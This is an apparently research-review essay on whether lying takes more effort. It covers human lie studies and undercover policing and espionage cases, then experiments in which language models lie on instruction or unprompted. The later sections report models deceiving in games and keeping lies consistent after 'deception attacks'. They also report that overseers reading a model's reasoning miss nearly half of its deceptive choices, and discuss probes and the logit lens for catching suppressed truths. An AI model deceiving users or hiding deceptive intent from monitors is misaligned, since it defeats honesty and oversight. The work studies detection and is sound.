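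According to this theory, the effort depends on the situation and on what the speaker has in memory. A woman whose friend has painted an ugly portrait of her can say "It's lovely" at once, but would have to think hard to find an honest answer that doesn't hurt her friend.

The surveys support part of the theory, since few people say they invent whole stories. Hartwig's mock suspects provide more direct evidence. Liars reported more mental demand than truth-tellers when their interviewers had been trained to use evidence strategically, but not when the interviewers were untrained. However, each kind of interviewer questioned about 20 liars, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

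In the first formal test of the theory, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages*, Morrison and colleagues (2026) predicted that deceivers would falsify information more often than they were vague, and be vague more often than they changed the subject. They also predicted that people would be more likely to falsify a piece of information the more awkward it was. Data from two institutions confirmed both predictions. These results support the theory's account of how people deceive, but the study did not address effort, so the theory's claims about mental load still need to be tested.

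Judee Burgoon, who helped develop the theory that liars have to do several things at once, replied to McCornack and colleagues in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (2015). She accepts that omissions and short answers can be easy, and that telling a dying patient the truth can be harder than offering false hope. A wife who spent the day with a lover can answer "How was your day?" with "fine", but she needs a longer story if her husband asks why she missed four calls.

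Burgoon still argues that lying takes more effort when everything else is equal, because even someone with a ready-made lie has to decide whether to use it. She cites a brain-scanning study in which people could choose whether to reveal embarrassing secrets, and a region involved in inhibition was active when they lied. As with other scans, this activity does not prove they were holding back the truth. Caso's study is better evidence for Burgoon's view. The students had two days to prepare and could draw on their own lives, yet both groups of liars found the interview about twice as hard as the truth-tellers did.

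Others have moved towards a middle position. *A Commentary on Information Manipulation Theory 2* agrees that lying is not inherently more demanding than telling the truth, but asks for a fuller description of the mental processes involved. Sporer's own theory says that lying strains working memory, but in *Deception and Cognitive Load* (2016) he criticises researchers who use load as their only explanation. He wants them to study how people produce both lies and truths, including how they use memories and general knowledge.

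Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Timed tests favour Burgoon's view that a lie takes longer than a true answer to the same simple question, though the difference is usually only a fraction of a second. McCornack and colleagues are more interested in whether the deception a person would choose takes more effort than the truth she wants to avoid. Researchers have much less evidence on that, because they seldom let people choose how to deceive.

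### Whether the tactics work

People may not describe their own tactics accurately. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?*, a student essay, compared what 299 mock suspects said they had done with transcripts of their interviews. Their accounts matched the transcripts for some strategies, such as having a cover story, but less well for others, such as giving detail. In the experiment on omission, people who claimed more strongly to have told everything did not report more of what they had seen and heard (r = 0.01), but those who said they had kept it simple mentioned somewhat fewer complications (r = −0.25).

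Even if liars describe their tactics accurately, that does not show that the tactics save effort or fool anyone. Verigin and colleagues did not test whether people who rated themselves good liars could deceive others. Someone may think he lies well because his friends are too polite to challenge him. Prisoners have more experience of police interviews than students do, but a sample of prisoners leaves out criminals whose lies kept them out of prison.

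Hartwig's thesis compared liars' confidence with their interviewers' verdicts. Among liars who faced untrained interviewers, 60% expected to be believed and 45% were. Among those who faced trained interviewers, 42% expected to be believed and 14% were. This second group contradicted the evidence more often because they did not know what it was. A suspect who denies going near the shop has almost nothing to invent or remember, but his fingerprints may be on a briefcase inside it.

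## Case reports from undercover policing and espionage

The mock suspects in Hartwig's experiments had to keep up a story for one interview, while some undercover police officers have kept up a false name, job and set of opinions for four or five years. Over that time, unlike in an hour in a laboratory, pretending can become a habit and an officer can grow attached to the people they are deceiving.

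A deception this long can turn out in three ways. Playing the part may become routine while the officer keeps doing the job his managers gave him. He may come to care more about the people he is spying on, or about his life among them, than about the job. Or the strain may become too much and end the operation.

Case reports can show that all three happen, but they provide little evidence of how often or why. They have no control group, so a divorce or breakdown during a deployment might have happened anyway. Most cases became public because something went wrong, and nearly everyone who describes them has a reputation, a pension or a legal claim at stake.

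### What researchers have measured

A few studies are more systematic. *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) examined whether a false identity can come back when an officer doesn't want it to. For example, he might introduce himself by his cover name at a family dinner. Forty-eight federal police officers spent three weeks practising undercover work. Half trained as operators, who actively play a false part, and half as coverpersons, who hide their identity more passively. The officers reported whether their own false identity had reappeared outside the exercises and whether they had seen colleagues act out theirs.

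Reappearances were more likely among officers who had changed their appearance for the role and among those who scored higher on a questionnaire about dissociation, which means feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Operators did not report more reappearances than coverpersons, though the researchers had expected them to. Some people may therefore be prone to the problem however actively they play the part.

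With only 48 people in the study, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Every officer practised hiding his identity, so the study had no comparison group. One class had also used hypnosis to picture an undercover self and the other had used ordinary imagination, which may have encouraged officers to notice or report that self reappearing. Three weeks of exercises are also a poor substitute for years in the field. Girodo's earlier paper, *Health and legal issues in undercover narcotics investigations* (1985), described psychological disturbances in real narcotics agents but rejected the popular idea that they develop multiple personalities.

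The sociologist Gary Marx's *Undercover* (1988) surveys American undercover policing through interviews and documents. It describes a Californian officer who rode with the Hell's Angels for 18 months. His work led to many arrests and his superiors praised it, but he also drank heavily, took drugs, got into fights and lost his family. He could not settle back into ordinary police work, resigned, robbed several banks and went to prison. The damage did not show in his results until the operation was over. But Marx was looking for the risks of undercover work, so his book would naturally contain more disasters than uneventful careers.

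### An unusually well-documented unit

The Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, spied on political groups from 1968 to 2008. A judge-led public inquiry has been examining it for years. According to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* (2026), the inquiry heard its last open oral evidence on the unit in September 2026. Police Spies Out of Lives, a group representing women whom officers deceived into relationships, expects the final report in 2027.

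The hearings have shown how incomplete a case record can be. An internal police report from about 2014 or 2015 listed 24 alleged sexual relationships involving 19 undercover officers. The Justice Gap reports that the inquiry has since identified seven more officers, while campaigners say that police spies deceived at least 60 women. One officer, HN60, denied any such relationship to police investigators in 2013 and to the inquiry in 2022, then admitted one in July 2026 after the inquiry received new information. Officers therefore have reasons to hide the attachments that would show whether their loyalties had shifted.

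There may continue to be less evidence about more recent deployments. In July 2026 the British government opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the scope of the inquiry's remaining work. Some inquiry participants boycotted the consultation because they believe ministers want to shut the inquiry down, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026).

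### When the part becomes routine

The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) reports that by early 1974 undercover officers routinely searched public records for a child who had died and took the child's name for their false identities. This gave an officer a real birth record to support his story and left him with less to invent.

Officers also did real work for the groups they joined. One became treasurer of a branch of the International Socialists, a Trotskyist group, and another became contacts secretary of a different branch. Like the embezzling accountant, they spent most of their time doing what an honest person in their position would have done.

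Under the name Peter Collins, an officer known as HN303 joined the Workers Revolutionary Party, a tightly controlled Trotskyist party that was on guard against spies. In 1975 the party got him to report on far-right groups, so he had to play a second role within the first. The inquiry found that he disliked this task. Yet he mastered the party's ideology, sent his managers detailed reports on its conferences and stayed undercover until 1977.

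He seems to have kept to his purpose through about three years of this, but the main evidence is that he kept sending good reports, and an officer whose sympathies had shifted slightly might have sent the same ones. Another officer's deployment lasted more than three years and ended "without incident", in the inquiry's words, which again is little evidence of how he felt.

The British intelligence officer Kim Philby is a clearer case because he acted on his hidden loyalty for decades. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934. He dropped his communist friends and reported on the Spanish Civil War for *The Times* from General Franco's side, which made him look like a conservative. In 1940 he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and he later ran its section for countering Soviet espionage. He left MI6 under suspicion in 1951, after two fellow spies fled, and escaped to Moscow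 in 1963.

Philby had little to invent, because his name, education, accent and friendships were all real. He had to hide his allegiance and his meetings with Soviet contacts. In a 1981 talk to East German intelligence officers, he described taking files out of the office in his briefcase in the evening and returning them the next morning after his contact had photographed them. To reach files outside his own area, he made friends with the archivist over drinks. He also said that his place in the British ruling class had protected him, because colleagues were reluctant to suspect one of their own.

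It is hard to say how much strain the deception put on Philby. He drank heavily, especially after he came under suspicion, but so did many colleagues who were not spying for anyone. He still did his official job well enough to win promotion. His memoir, *My Silent War* (1968), presents him as steadily loyal to one side, but he wrote it in Moscow, where he depended on the Soviet authorities and had good reason to claim that loyalty. Better evidence of it is that he passed on secrets for years when he could have stopped, though a spy who stops may fear that his handlers will expose him.

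### Mike Chitty's second life

Mike Chitty of the Special Demonstration Squad spent four years from April 1983 in the South London Animal Movement under the name Mike Blake. About two years after the deployment ended, he secretly went back to his old friends as Blake while still working as a policeman. Burns (2021), in *A Satirical Commentary on Lambert's Chitty Report*, reproduces a 1994 internal account of the case by Bob Lambert, then the unit's operations manager.

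Chitty's official role had been easy to play. The group held meetings, gave out leaflets and socialised, and he avoided the more militant activists who broke into laboratories. Lambert thought nobody suspected Chitty because a spy would surely have wanted to learn about serious crimes. Chitty wasn't trying to, so he asked few suspicious questions and had little to explain.

For the unauthorised return, he used cover documents he had failed to hand back, a contact address and a separate car. When friends asked how he could afford his lifestyle, he told them he raced cars and worked as a mechanic for other drivers. The lie was based on something true, since his police colleagues knew he spent much of his time on club racing. The racing story also linked his two identities. He gave someone who knew him as Blake a photograph of himself celebrating a win in 1990, although everyone at the track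 knew him as Chitty.

The double life took time and money, and his police work seems to have suffered. In one office post, colleagues noticed that he produced little and was often out "on enquiries". He later moved to protection duties, where staff noticed that he claimed far more mileage than his partner. He had bought petrol in Redhill, for instance, while officially on duty in Wiltshire. When a superintendent confronted him in June 1992, he broke down in tears and went on sick leave. In February 1994, after receiving formal disciplinary charges, he disappeared for a week. The police found his abandoned car on the coast and began an air and sea search before he turned up.

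By then he had led a double life undetected for more than two years. His collapse came when he faced punishment, so it is weak evidence that the pretence itself had worn him out. Lambert acknowledged that many officers who had never pretended to be anyone else would find two years under investigation hard to bear.

Chitty said that he had Stockholm syndrome, a bond that some hostages form with their captors, and that he felt guilty about betraying the activists. Lambert believed that Chitty had gone back for romance, friendship, cannabis and rock music, and that he felt guilty about letting down the unit. Powerbase's *Mike Chitty*, a summary drawn from a book by two journalists, also says that he tried to restart a relationship with a woman he had met undercover.

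Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Chitty wanted an ill-health pension instead of dismissal. Lambert wanted to protect the unit, and it suited him to blame the problem on one badly chosen officer. According to Burns, Lambert himself had fathered a child with a woman he deceived while undercover. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 14 October 2024* (2024) states that Chitty has not given his side to the inquiry in person because he would not give evidence and the inquiry believes he lives abroad.

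On either account, Chitty came to value his life as Blake, but there is less sign that he adopted the activists' cause. He threatened to expose the unit, but Lambert thought he was unlikely to do it, partly because that would also have ended his Mike Blake identity. A person can become attached to a role without adopting its beliefs or entirely giving up his old loyalties.

### Other officers who went back

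Lambert believed in 1994 that no officer besides Chitty had made an unauthorised return. He counted four officers out of more than eighty, or under 5%, who had damaged the unit's reputation. But Chitty's return had gone unnoticed for years, and anyone who returned without getting caught would count as a success in that tally.

Later cases involved similar attachments. Jim Boyling infiltrated the environmental group Reclaim the Streets as Jim Sutton and deceived an activist known as Rosa into a relationship in 1999. The Morning Star's *Spycop booted out the Met for gross misconduct* reports that he resumed the relationship after leaving the unit, married her and had two children with her. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance reports that the disciplinary charges against him included revealing secret information to her. His private life apparently began to override his duty to the police.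 Rosa described him as controlling and violent, so it would be wrong to assume that he had come to share her politics or was simply in love.

James Thomson's false identity lasted even longer. He worked undercover from 1997 to 2002 and had a one-year relationship with a woman known as Ellie, who gave evidence in October and November 2025. He stayed in touch with her for another 16 years without revealing his real identity, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 23 Oct 2025* (2025). The police no longer needed the deception, but telling her the truth would have meant admitting all the earlier lies. Maintaining a false identity may sometimes be easier than confessing to it, even when it no longer serves a purpose.

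### When the strain ends the operation

An undercover officer called HN351 joined the unit in spring 1974 and was reporting on the International Socialists in north London by November. In January 1975 he became his branch's organiser for *Socialist Worker*, the group's newspaper. He told the Undercover Policing Inquiry that he found the deployment debilitating and exhausting and decided he was not suited to it. His managers agreed at once to let him leave, and he had left the field by 2 April.

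His reports mostly covered routine party business, so danger may not have been the main problem. Evenings of political meetings on top of a normal working life could tire anyone, including a sincere member. HN351's case is still important because he caused no scandal. People who find a long deception too hard and quietly ask to stop are the least likely to appear in journalism or memoirs, and their absence makes undercover work look easier to sustain than it is.

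Losing the role can also be a strain. In 1988 managers decided that Stefan Scutt's operation was unsound and abruptly withdrew him. Lambert reported that Scutt went missing from home and later turned up wandering in York. Scutt was eventually discharged because of a medical condition. Lambert attributed the condition to problems that predated the job, but he also criticised how managers had ended the deployment.

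### Whether acting a part changes the actor

Short experiments offer some evidence that people come to resemble the part they play. In *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation* (1992), Dianne Tice had students present themselves as having a particular trait, such as being outgoing. Students who did this in public later described themselves as more like the part than those who did so in private, and their later behavior changed too. An undercover officer performs for other people every day, so on this evidence he should be especially likely to change. However, most people already have traits like these to some degree, which makes them much easier to adopt than an opposing set of political beliefs.

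In a larger test, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) studied beliefs by having 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who freely choose to argue against their own view feel uncomfortable about the contradiction and change their view to reduce that discomfort. People with more choice should therefore change more, but they did not. Those who argued against their own view did end up closer to the essay's position than those who wrote about something neutral, but they may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. The experiment measured attitudes straight after one essay, so it can't show whether years of arguing for a cause would convert someone who was secretly working against it.

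If people do come to feel what they first pretended to feel, deceiving should become easier, because someone who really likes his companions no longer has to fake it. But that liking also gives him a reason to abandon his mission. Lambert's comparison of postings fits this. He wrote that officers among the far right sometimes strongly disliked their companions and had no wish to return, and that those in strict far-left parties were relieved to leave. All the officers who had worked among animal rights activists admitted to close friendships and some sympathy for the cause. The officers who had to pretend the most seem to have formed the weakest attachments. These are one manager's impressions, though, and his officers may not have told him everything.

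Philby's part suited him at least as well as Chitty's suited Chitty, yet Philby kept his purpose. The difference may be that Philby acted on his purpose each time he handed over a file, while Chitty spent four years among people of little interest to the police and had few occasions to remember why he was there. If so, a hidden aim is most at risk when the person who holds it rarely has to act on it. Whether training could wear away an AI's hidden goal in the same way is a separate question. These two cases can't settle the point even for people, because the men differed in almost everything else.

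## Experiments on language models: whether lying takes more reasoning

Nobody could measure how much effort Philby's deception took, but researchers can at least count the reasoning tokens a language model writes before each answer and see whether it writes more before a lie. They can also check its answers for contradictions and other signs of deception.

### Reasoning tokens as a counterpart to reaction time

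Since a forward pass can't take longer over a hard question, counting reasoning tokens is the nearest thing to timing a person.

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared people with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, on seven kinds of problem. Within each kind, the model tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.57. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, though that figure rests on only seven averages. MIT News reports that arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and the model, and that the most demanding was the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another.

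The match between human and model thinking effort doesn't hold for every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match even after allowing for question length, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for tasks with made-up words.

A correlation also doesn't show that a model needs the tokens it writes. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reason more than usual, less than usual, or not at all. On five of six kinds of problem, this barely changed its accuracy. They suspect that models write more about hard problems because harder problems had longer solutions in their training examples.

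Hu and Wang defend the comparison with people. They tested the same model and a smaller version of it on pairs of arithmetic problems, one harder than the other, such as adding three numbers instead of two. The harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. But they too think training largely determines how many tokens the models use on a problem, because a setting meant to control the models' effort hardly changed the number.

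A model may therefore write 300 tokens before a lie that it could have told after 50. The token count could still help an overseer find lies. The extra tokens are weaker evidence that lying would lower a model's score in training, unless developers reward short reasoning or limit its length.

### Answers from a truth-teller, a liar and a "bullshitter"

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to a timed lie test. They gave 210 multiple-choice questions to three models that anyone can download (Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B). Some questions required the model to apply a rule, such as deciding whether a student who lied about handing in an assignment had broken a rule against misleading people. Others were about what most people believe or what someone ought to do.

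The model had to play one of three roles: a truth-teller who always says what is true, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether what they say is true. It also had to think carefully, step by step, and then answer with a single letter. The analysis covered 11 to 20 answers per model for each question in each role. The models kept no memory of earlier questions.

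The models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and falsely at least 96% of the time as liars. Morales and colleagues left out the exceptions. Truthful answers took 10.3% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma, 50.9% fewer in GPT-OSS and 68.0% fewer in Qwen. In other words, Qwen used 32 tokens on a truthful answer for every 100 it used on a lie. Since 100 / 32 ≈ 3.1, its lies took about three times as many tokens. The table gives all the results in this form:

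| Model | Truth-teller | Liar | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 1 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3.13 | 4.05 |

The ratios compare geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the influence of a few very long answers. The figures for Gemma understate the difference because they leave out the answers it gave without reasoning. It skipped reasoning on 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller but only 5.8% as a liar. Counting those answers as zero tokens would raise its ratio for lies from 1.11 to roughly 1.5.

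The results held for nearly every kind of question. The exception was Gemma's answers to questions about what most people believe, where lies took only about 2% more tokens than truthful answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effects in GPT-OSS and Qwen look much larger than the human lie effect. In the timed tests that Verschuere and colleagues pooled, people under no extra mental load took only about 1.2 times as long to lie as to tell the truth. But reaction times include reading the question and pressing a key, which shrinks the proportional difference. Experimenters also usually tell people to answer quickly, while the models were told to think carefully.

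### What the extra tokens are for

Morales and colleagues found that the bullshitter role took more tokens than telling the truth in all three models. It took about as many as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29.4% more than lying in Qwen. They had predicted that it would take the fewest, because someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out or hold it back.

GPT-OSS provides the strongest evidence against suppression as the main explanation. As a bullshitter, it chose the correct answer 76.1% of the time but used about twice as many tokens as it did as a truth-teller. It can hardly have needed the extra tokens to suppress correct answers that it then gave. Its false answers were too few to account for the difference, unless they took about 20 times as many tokens as truthful ones.

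Some of the extra tokens probably went into working out an odd role. Qwen's reasoning included the question "If I am a bullshitter, do I answer correctly?" The instructions also called for both indifference to the truth and careful thought, and GPT-OSS wrote about this conflict. Other tokens may have come from the models' training to be honest. In both the liar and bullshitter roles, Qwen wrote about whether the role was a test of its safety rules. A liar's extra tokens could have the same sources, even if suppressing the truth took no work.

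Lying also involved an extra choice, because a liar who has found the correct answer still has to pick one of three false ones. Williams and colleagues found that having to choose between lies slows people down too.

Some of the reasoning did resemble suppression. After working out that D was correct, GPT-OSS wrote that it "must give a false answer, i.e., not D". Qwen sometimes looked for the most plausible false answer, which is closer to real deception. But these are selected examples, and Morales and colleagues did not count how often each kind of reasoning occurred.

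The bullshitter role was a poor control, as the researchers acknowledge. Choosing at random between four answers would give the right one 25% of the time. Gemma was right only 11.9% of the time in this role, so it mostly behaved like a liar, while Qwen was right 41.2% of the time. A better control would be an equally odd but honest role, such as giving the correct answer in an agreed code that shifts every letter by one. If that took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens would probably have little to do with dishonesty.

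Morales and colleagues hope that token counts will help detect lies when a company hides the text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI, for example, hides the text but reports the number of tokens. However, the researchers compared average token counts for the same questions across roles. A user who sees one answer after 400 tokens doesn't know how many an honest answer would have taken, just as an interviewer doesn't know how quickly a stranger normally speaks.

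### When nobody tells the model to deceive

A model that lies on instruction doesn't have to decide whether to lie, and it doesn't have to convince anyone. The same is true of a person in an experiment who presses NO because blue labels are the cue to lie.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, studied whether 18 models would deceive without being told to. The models played simple games in which each player chose A or B and the model sent the other player a message about its own choice. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a model could benefit by misreporting its choice. Eleven models did this significantly more often when the message came before the other player's move than when it came too late to matter, so their false messages were not just random errors.

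The four models that wrote out their reasoning wrote more of it before misleading messages than before accurate ones. This is the best evidence that odd instructions don't fully explain the extra tokens. But Taylor and Bergen had not planned this comparison, and they did not control which games ended in deception. A model that happened to reason for longer may have been more likely to notice that deceiving would benefit it, in which case the longer reasoning caused the deception rather than resulting from it. Taylor and Bergen also suggest that training to be honest may conflict with training to reason towards a goal, and that this conflict makes the reasoning longer.

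Morales and colleagues cite a similar finding that reasoning tends to be longer when it leaves out information that influenced the answer than when it mentions that information. Leaving something out is not always deception, but the finding suggests that hiding something need not make a model's reasoning shorter.

Experiments that instruct a model to lie can show how much more it writes when lying is unusual for it, but they are a poor guide to a model that deceives routinely. Morales and colleagues point out that a model without honesty training might lie with little effort, because it would have no honest habit to overcome. Rehearsing particular lies removed most of the delay in people, and training could do the same for a model. On the other hand, a model that deceives unprompted has to work out when deceiving would help, a step that a model instructed to lie doesn't need.

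### Whether reasoning favours honesty

Reasoning may also affect whether a model deceives. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families and on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model chose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and admitting whose work it was means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

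When the models had to choose immediately, they chose the honest option about 80% of the time. They chose it more often when they had to reason first, and generally more often the longer they reasoned, up to 64 sentences. For Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning increased honesty, but the amount of reasoning made little difference. Sometimes the instruction to reason changed a model's choice before it had written any reasoning.

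Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people became more honest under time pressure. But the human evidence is mixed, because Köbis and colleagues found that relying on intuition increased cheating when the victim was abstract.

The result also seems to conflict with Taylor and Bergen, who found that models trained to reason misreported their choices more often than closely related models without that training. Yuan and colleagues, however, compared the same model with and without reasoning. Taylor and Bergen's games also rewarded only points, whereas a dilemma about a teammate's credit is openly about honesty. Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing whatever its instructions and training emphasise, which would increase deception in the games and reduce it in the dilemma.

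Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning reveals the decision. They had Gemini 3 Flash predict the largest Gemma model's choice from its reasoning, cut off just before the decision. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when Gemma chose honesty, but only about 53% when it chose deception.

The 53% is better than guesswork because Gemini rarely mistook honest decisions for deceptive ones. For every 100 decisions of each kind, it correctly predicted deception 53 times and wrongly predicted it only 3 times, so its predictions of deception were right in 53 / 56 ≈ 95% of cases. The problem for an overseer is the other 47 deceptive decisions, which looked honest until the end. In a rougher test that cut the reasoning off after 1,000 words, Gemini recognised 70% of deceptive decisions by Gemma, 81% by Qwen and 73% by Olmo, though some of those texts had probably already revealed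 the decision.

Deceptive choices were also less stable than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason again from the start, or added small random changes to their internal activations. With each method, deceptive choices flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest that deception occupies a smaller and less stable region of a model's possible internal states.

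Much of this difference could arise simply because deceptive choices are rarer. Suppose a model chooses honesty in 80 of 100 dilemmas, then reasons through all 100 again and chooses honesty in 80. If 10 honest choices have become deceptive, 10 deceptive ones must have become honest to keep the total at 80. The flip rate is then 10 / 80 = 12.5% for honest choices and 10 / 20 = 50% for deceptive ones, even if deception is not inherently fragile.

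A different test is less open to this objection. Yuan and colleagues interrupted models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them choose between honesty and deception. They used equal numbers of cases in which reasoning had changed the choice from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. The models stuck with the honest option for longer stretches and took longer to settle on deception than on honesty, which is a little like a lie effect. But the models had usually settled on a choice long before they stopped writing, which is another reason to doubt that they needed all those tokens.

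These models recommended an option in a story and didn't deceive anyone. A model might advise a user to keep quiet about a teammate's work without misleading the user, or it might mislead the user while advising honesty. Yuan and colleagues accept that their method can't show what a model would do under real pressure.

### Making a lie sound true

Even a lie that takes few tokens has to be believed to be of much use. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and Meta's Llama 3.3 could rewrite statements, without changing their meaning, so that a program trained to detect lies would misjudge them. Each had up to ten attempts per statement and received the program's verdict and confidence level after each one.

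| Task | Success: people | Success: Llama | Attempts: people | Attempts: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a lie seem true | 52.7% | 90.6% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Make a true statement seem false | 52.2% | 4.2% | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The attempt counts are the average number of attempts needed to reach the best result. Llama needed significantly fewer attempts than people when disguising lies, but the difference for true statements could be due to chance.

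Llama's failure at the second task makes its success at the first less impressive. It seems to have made the same generic changes in both tasks, ones the program associated with truth, while people used cues to deception more deliberately. An ordinary fluent style may therefore disguise a lie without any special skill at lying. The experiment also did not measure how much work each attempt took, and Llama was revising other people's lies rather than concealing something it knew.

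### Keeping a lie going

Giving a single false answer is easier than keeping later answers consistent with it. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told five models to deceive consistently throughout a conversation. Each model answered a trivia, translation or arithmetic question that it could normally get right. If its answer was false, the researchers had it write about something unrelated, then asked a follow-up question that depended on the lie.

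OpenAI's o1 gave a false answer to 70.5% of the initial questions when the instruction came from the system's operator. After a false answer, it deceived again 91.1% of the time, and 75.4% of those second lies were consistent with the first. GPT-4o's second lies were also mostly consistent with its first, at up to 87.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 lied in 80% to 99% of their initial answers but lied again only 7% to 8% of the time, and only about half of those second lies were consistent with the first.

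The weaker models may have gone back to the truth because lies are harder to keep up, or because they stopped following an old instruction once the subject changed, which could happen with any unusual instruction. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining the instruction with their earlier answer. A control group of models told to keep up an honest but unusual habit, such as answering in rhyme, would help to separate these explanations. The models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about newer ones.

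*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which GPT-4.1 had to keep up a deception against people. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of the model about an incident such as a stolen password. One copy had to tell the truth and the other was free to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions before deciding which one to shut down. Both copies had instructions to avoid being chosen.

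The deceptive copy's answers were slightly shorter, averaging 70.7 words against 75.1. It hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest copy, and it asked the player a question about three times as often. A simple statistical program that used these signs and the number of ellipses identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time, while the players did so 56.6% of the time, little better than guessing.

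Like many human liars, the deceptive copy said a little less and tried to deflect questions. This may have been a tactic rather than a sign of strain, especially since the two copies had different stories. In the case about stolen bank passwords, for example, the honest copy had an embarrassing malfunction to explain. The game did not measure reasoning tokens, so it can't show whether the deceptive copy's answers took more reasoning.

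Players who used all eight questions identified the deceiver 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average for all 415 completed games. Longer interrogations might have exposed more lies if the lies had become harder to sustain. However, four answers may be too few for contradictions to build up. Players also chose when to stop, so those who found the case hard may have asked more questions.

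## Measurements inside language models: whether the truth is computed and then overridden

Reasoning tokens show how much a model writes before it lies, but not how it computes each token. With people, researchers had to infer from arm movements and brain scans whether a liar first recalls the truth and then holds it back. In a language model, they can record every intermediate number, change some of them and run the model again.

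### Reading a model's layers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which several of these experiments used, has 32 layers, and each one adds to the activation. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, such as the word "lie" in an instruction, and then the MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

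The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula:

scores after layer ℓ = W × h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ and W is the unembedding matrix.

Imagine a toy model with four layers and a vocabulary of two words, Canberra and Sydney. Its activations have only two numbers. The unembedding matrix takes the first as the score for Canberra, a, and the second as the score for Sydney, b. The probability of Canberra is then eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Someone tells the model to lie about the capital of Australia, and the table shows two ways it could end up with Sydney:

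| After layer | Override: activation | Override: Canberra | Early lie: activation | Early lie: Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | (0, 0) | 50% |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 88% | (0, 1) | 27% |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 95% | (0, 2) | 12% |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 5% | (1, 4) | 5% |

In the override case, Canberra has the highest score in the middle layers until layer 4 subtracts 2 from it and adds 4 to Sydney's score. In the early-lie case, Canberra never has the highest score.

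In practice, the logit lens can misread the middle layers because training does not normally prepare them for the unembedding matrix. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes a remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that information used by later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token.

A probe can find some of what the lens misses. It is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation. But a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Researchers find out what the model uses through ablation, in which they remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and see whether the answer changes.

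### What would count as an override

A model might also say "Sydney" because it never represents the truth at all. Such a model could look the same through the logit lens as the early liar in the table. But a deliberate liar has to use the truth somewhere, if only to avoid saying it by accident. A probe should therefore be able to find the truth in a deliberate liar, and removing the right components should restore the true answer. Removing components can't restore an answer the model never learned.

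Convincing evidence of an override would show that the middle layers represent the truth as clearly when the model lies as when it is honest, and that later layers then suppress it. Disabling those later layers should restore the true answer without simply blocking the model's access to the instruction to lie.

### Where the lie takes shape

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions with and without an instruction to lie. Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the user's question and the answer. When the model was about to lie about Australia's capital, the logit lens showed candidate answers such as Sydney and Melbourne at these tokens, in the middle and late layers. Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal. It looks more like preparing a lie early than overriding the truth, because the candidates they describe are false.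 The true answer could still be present without ranking first.

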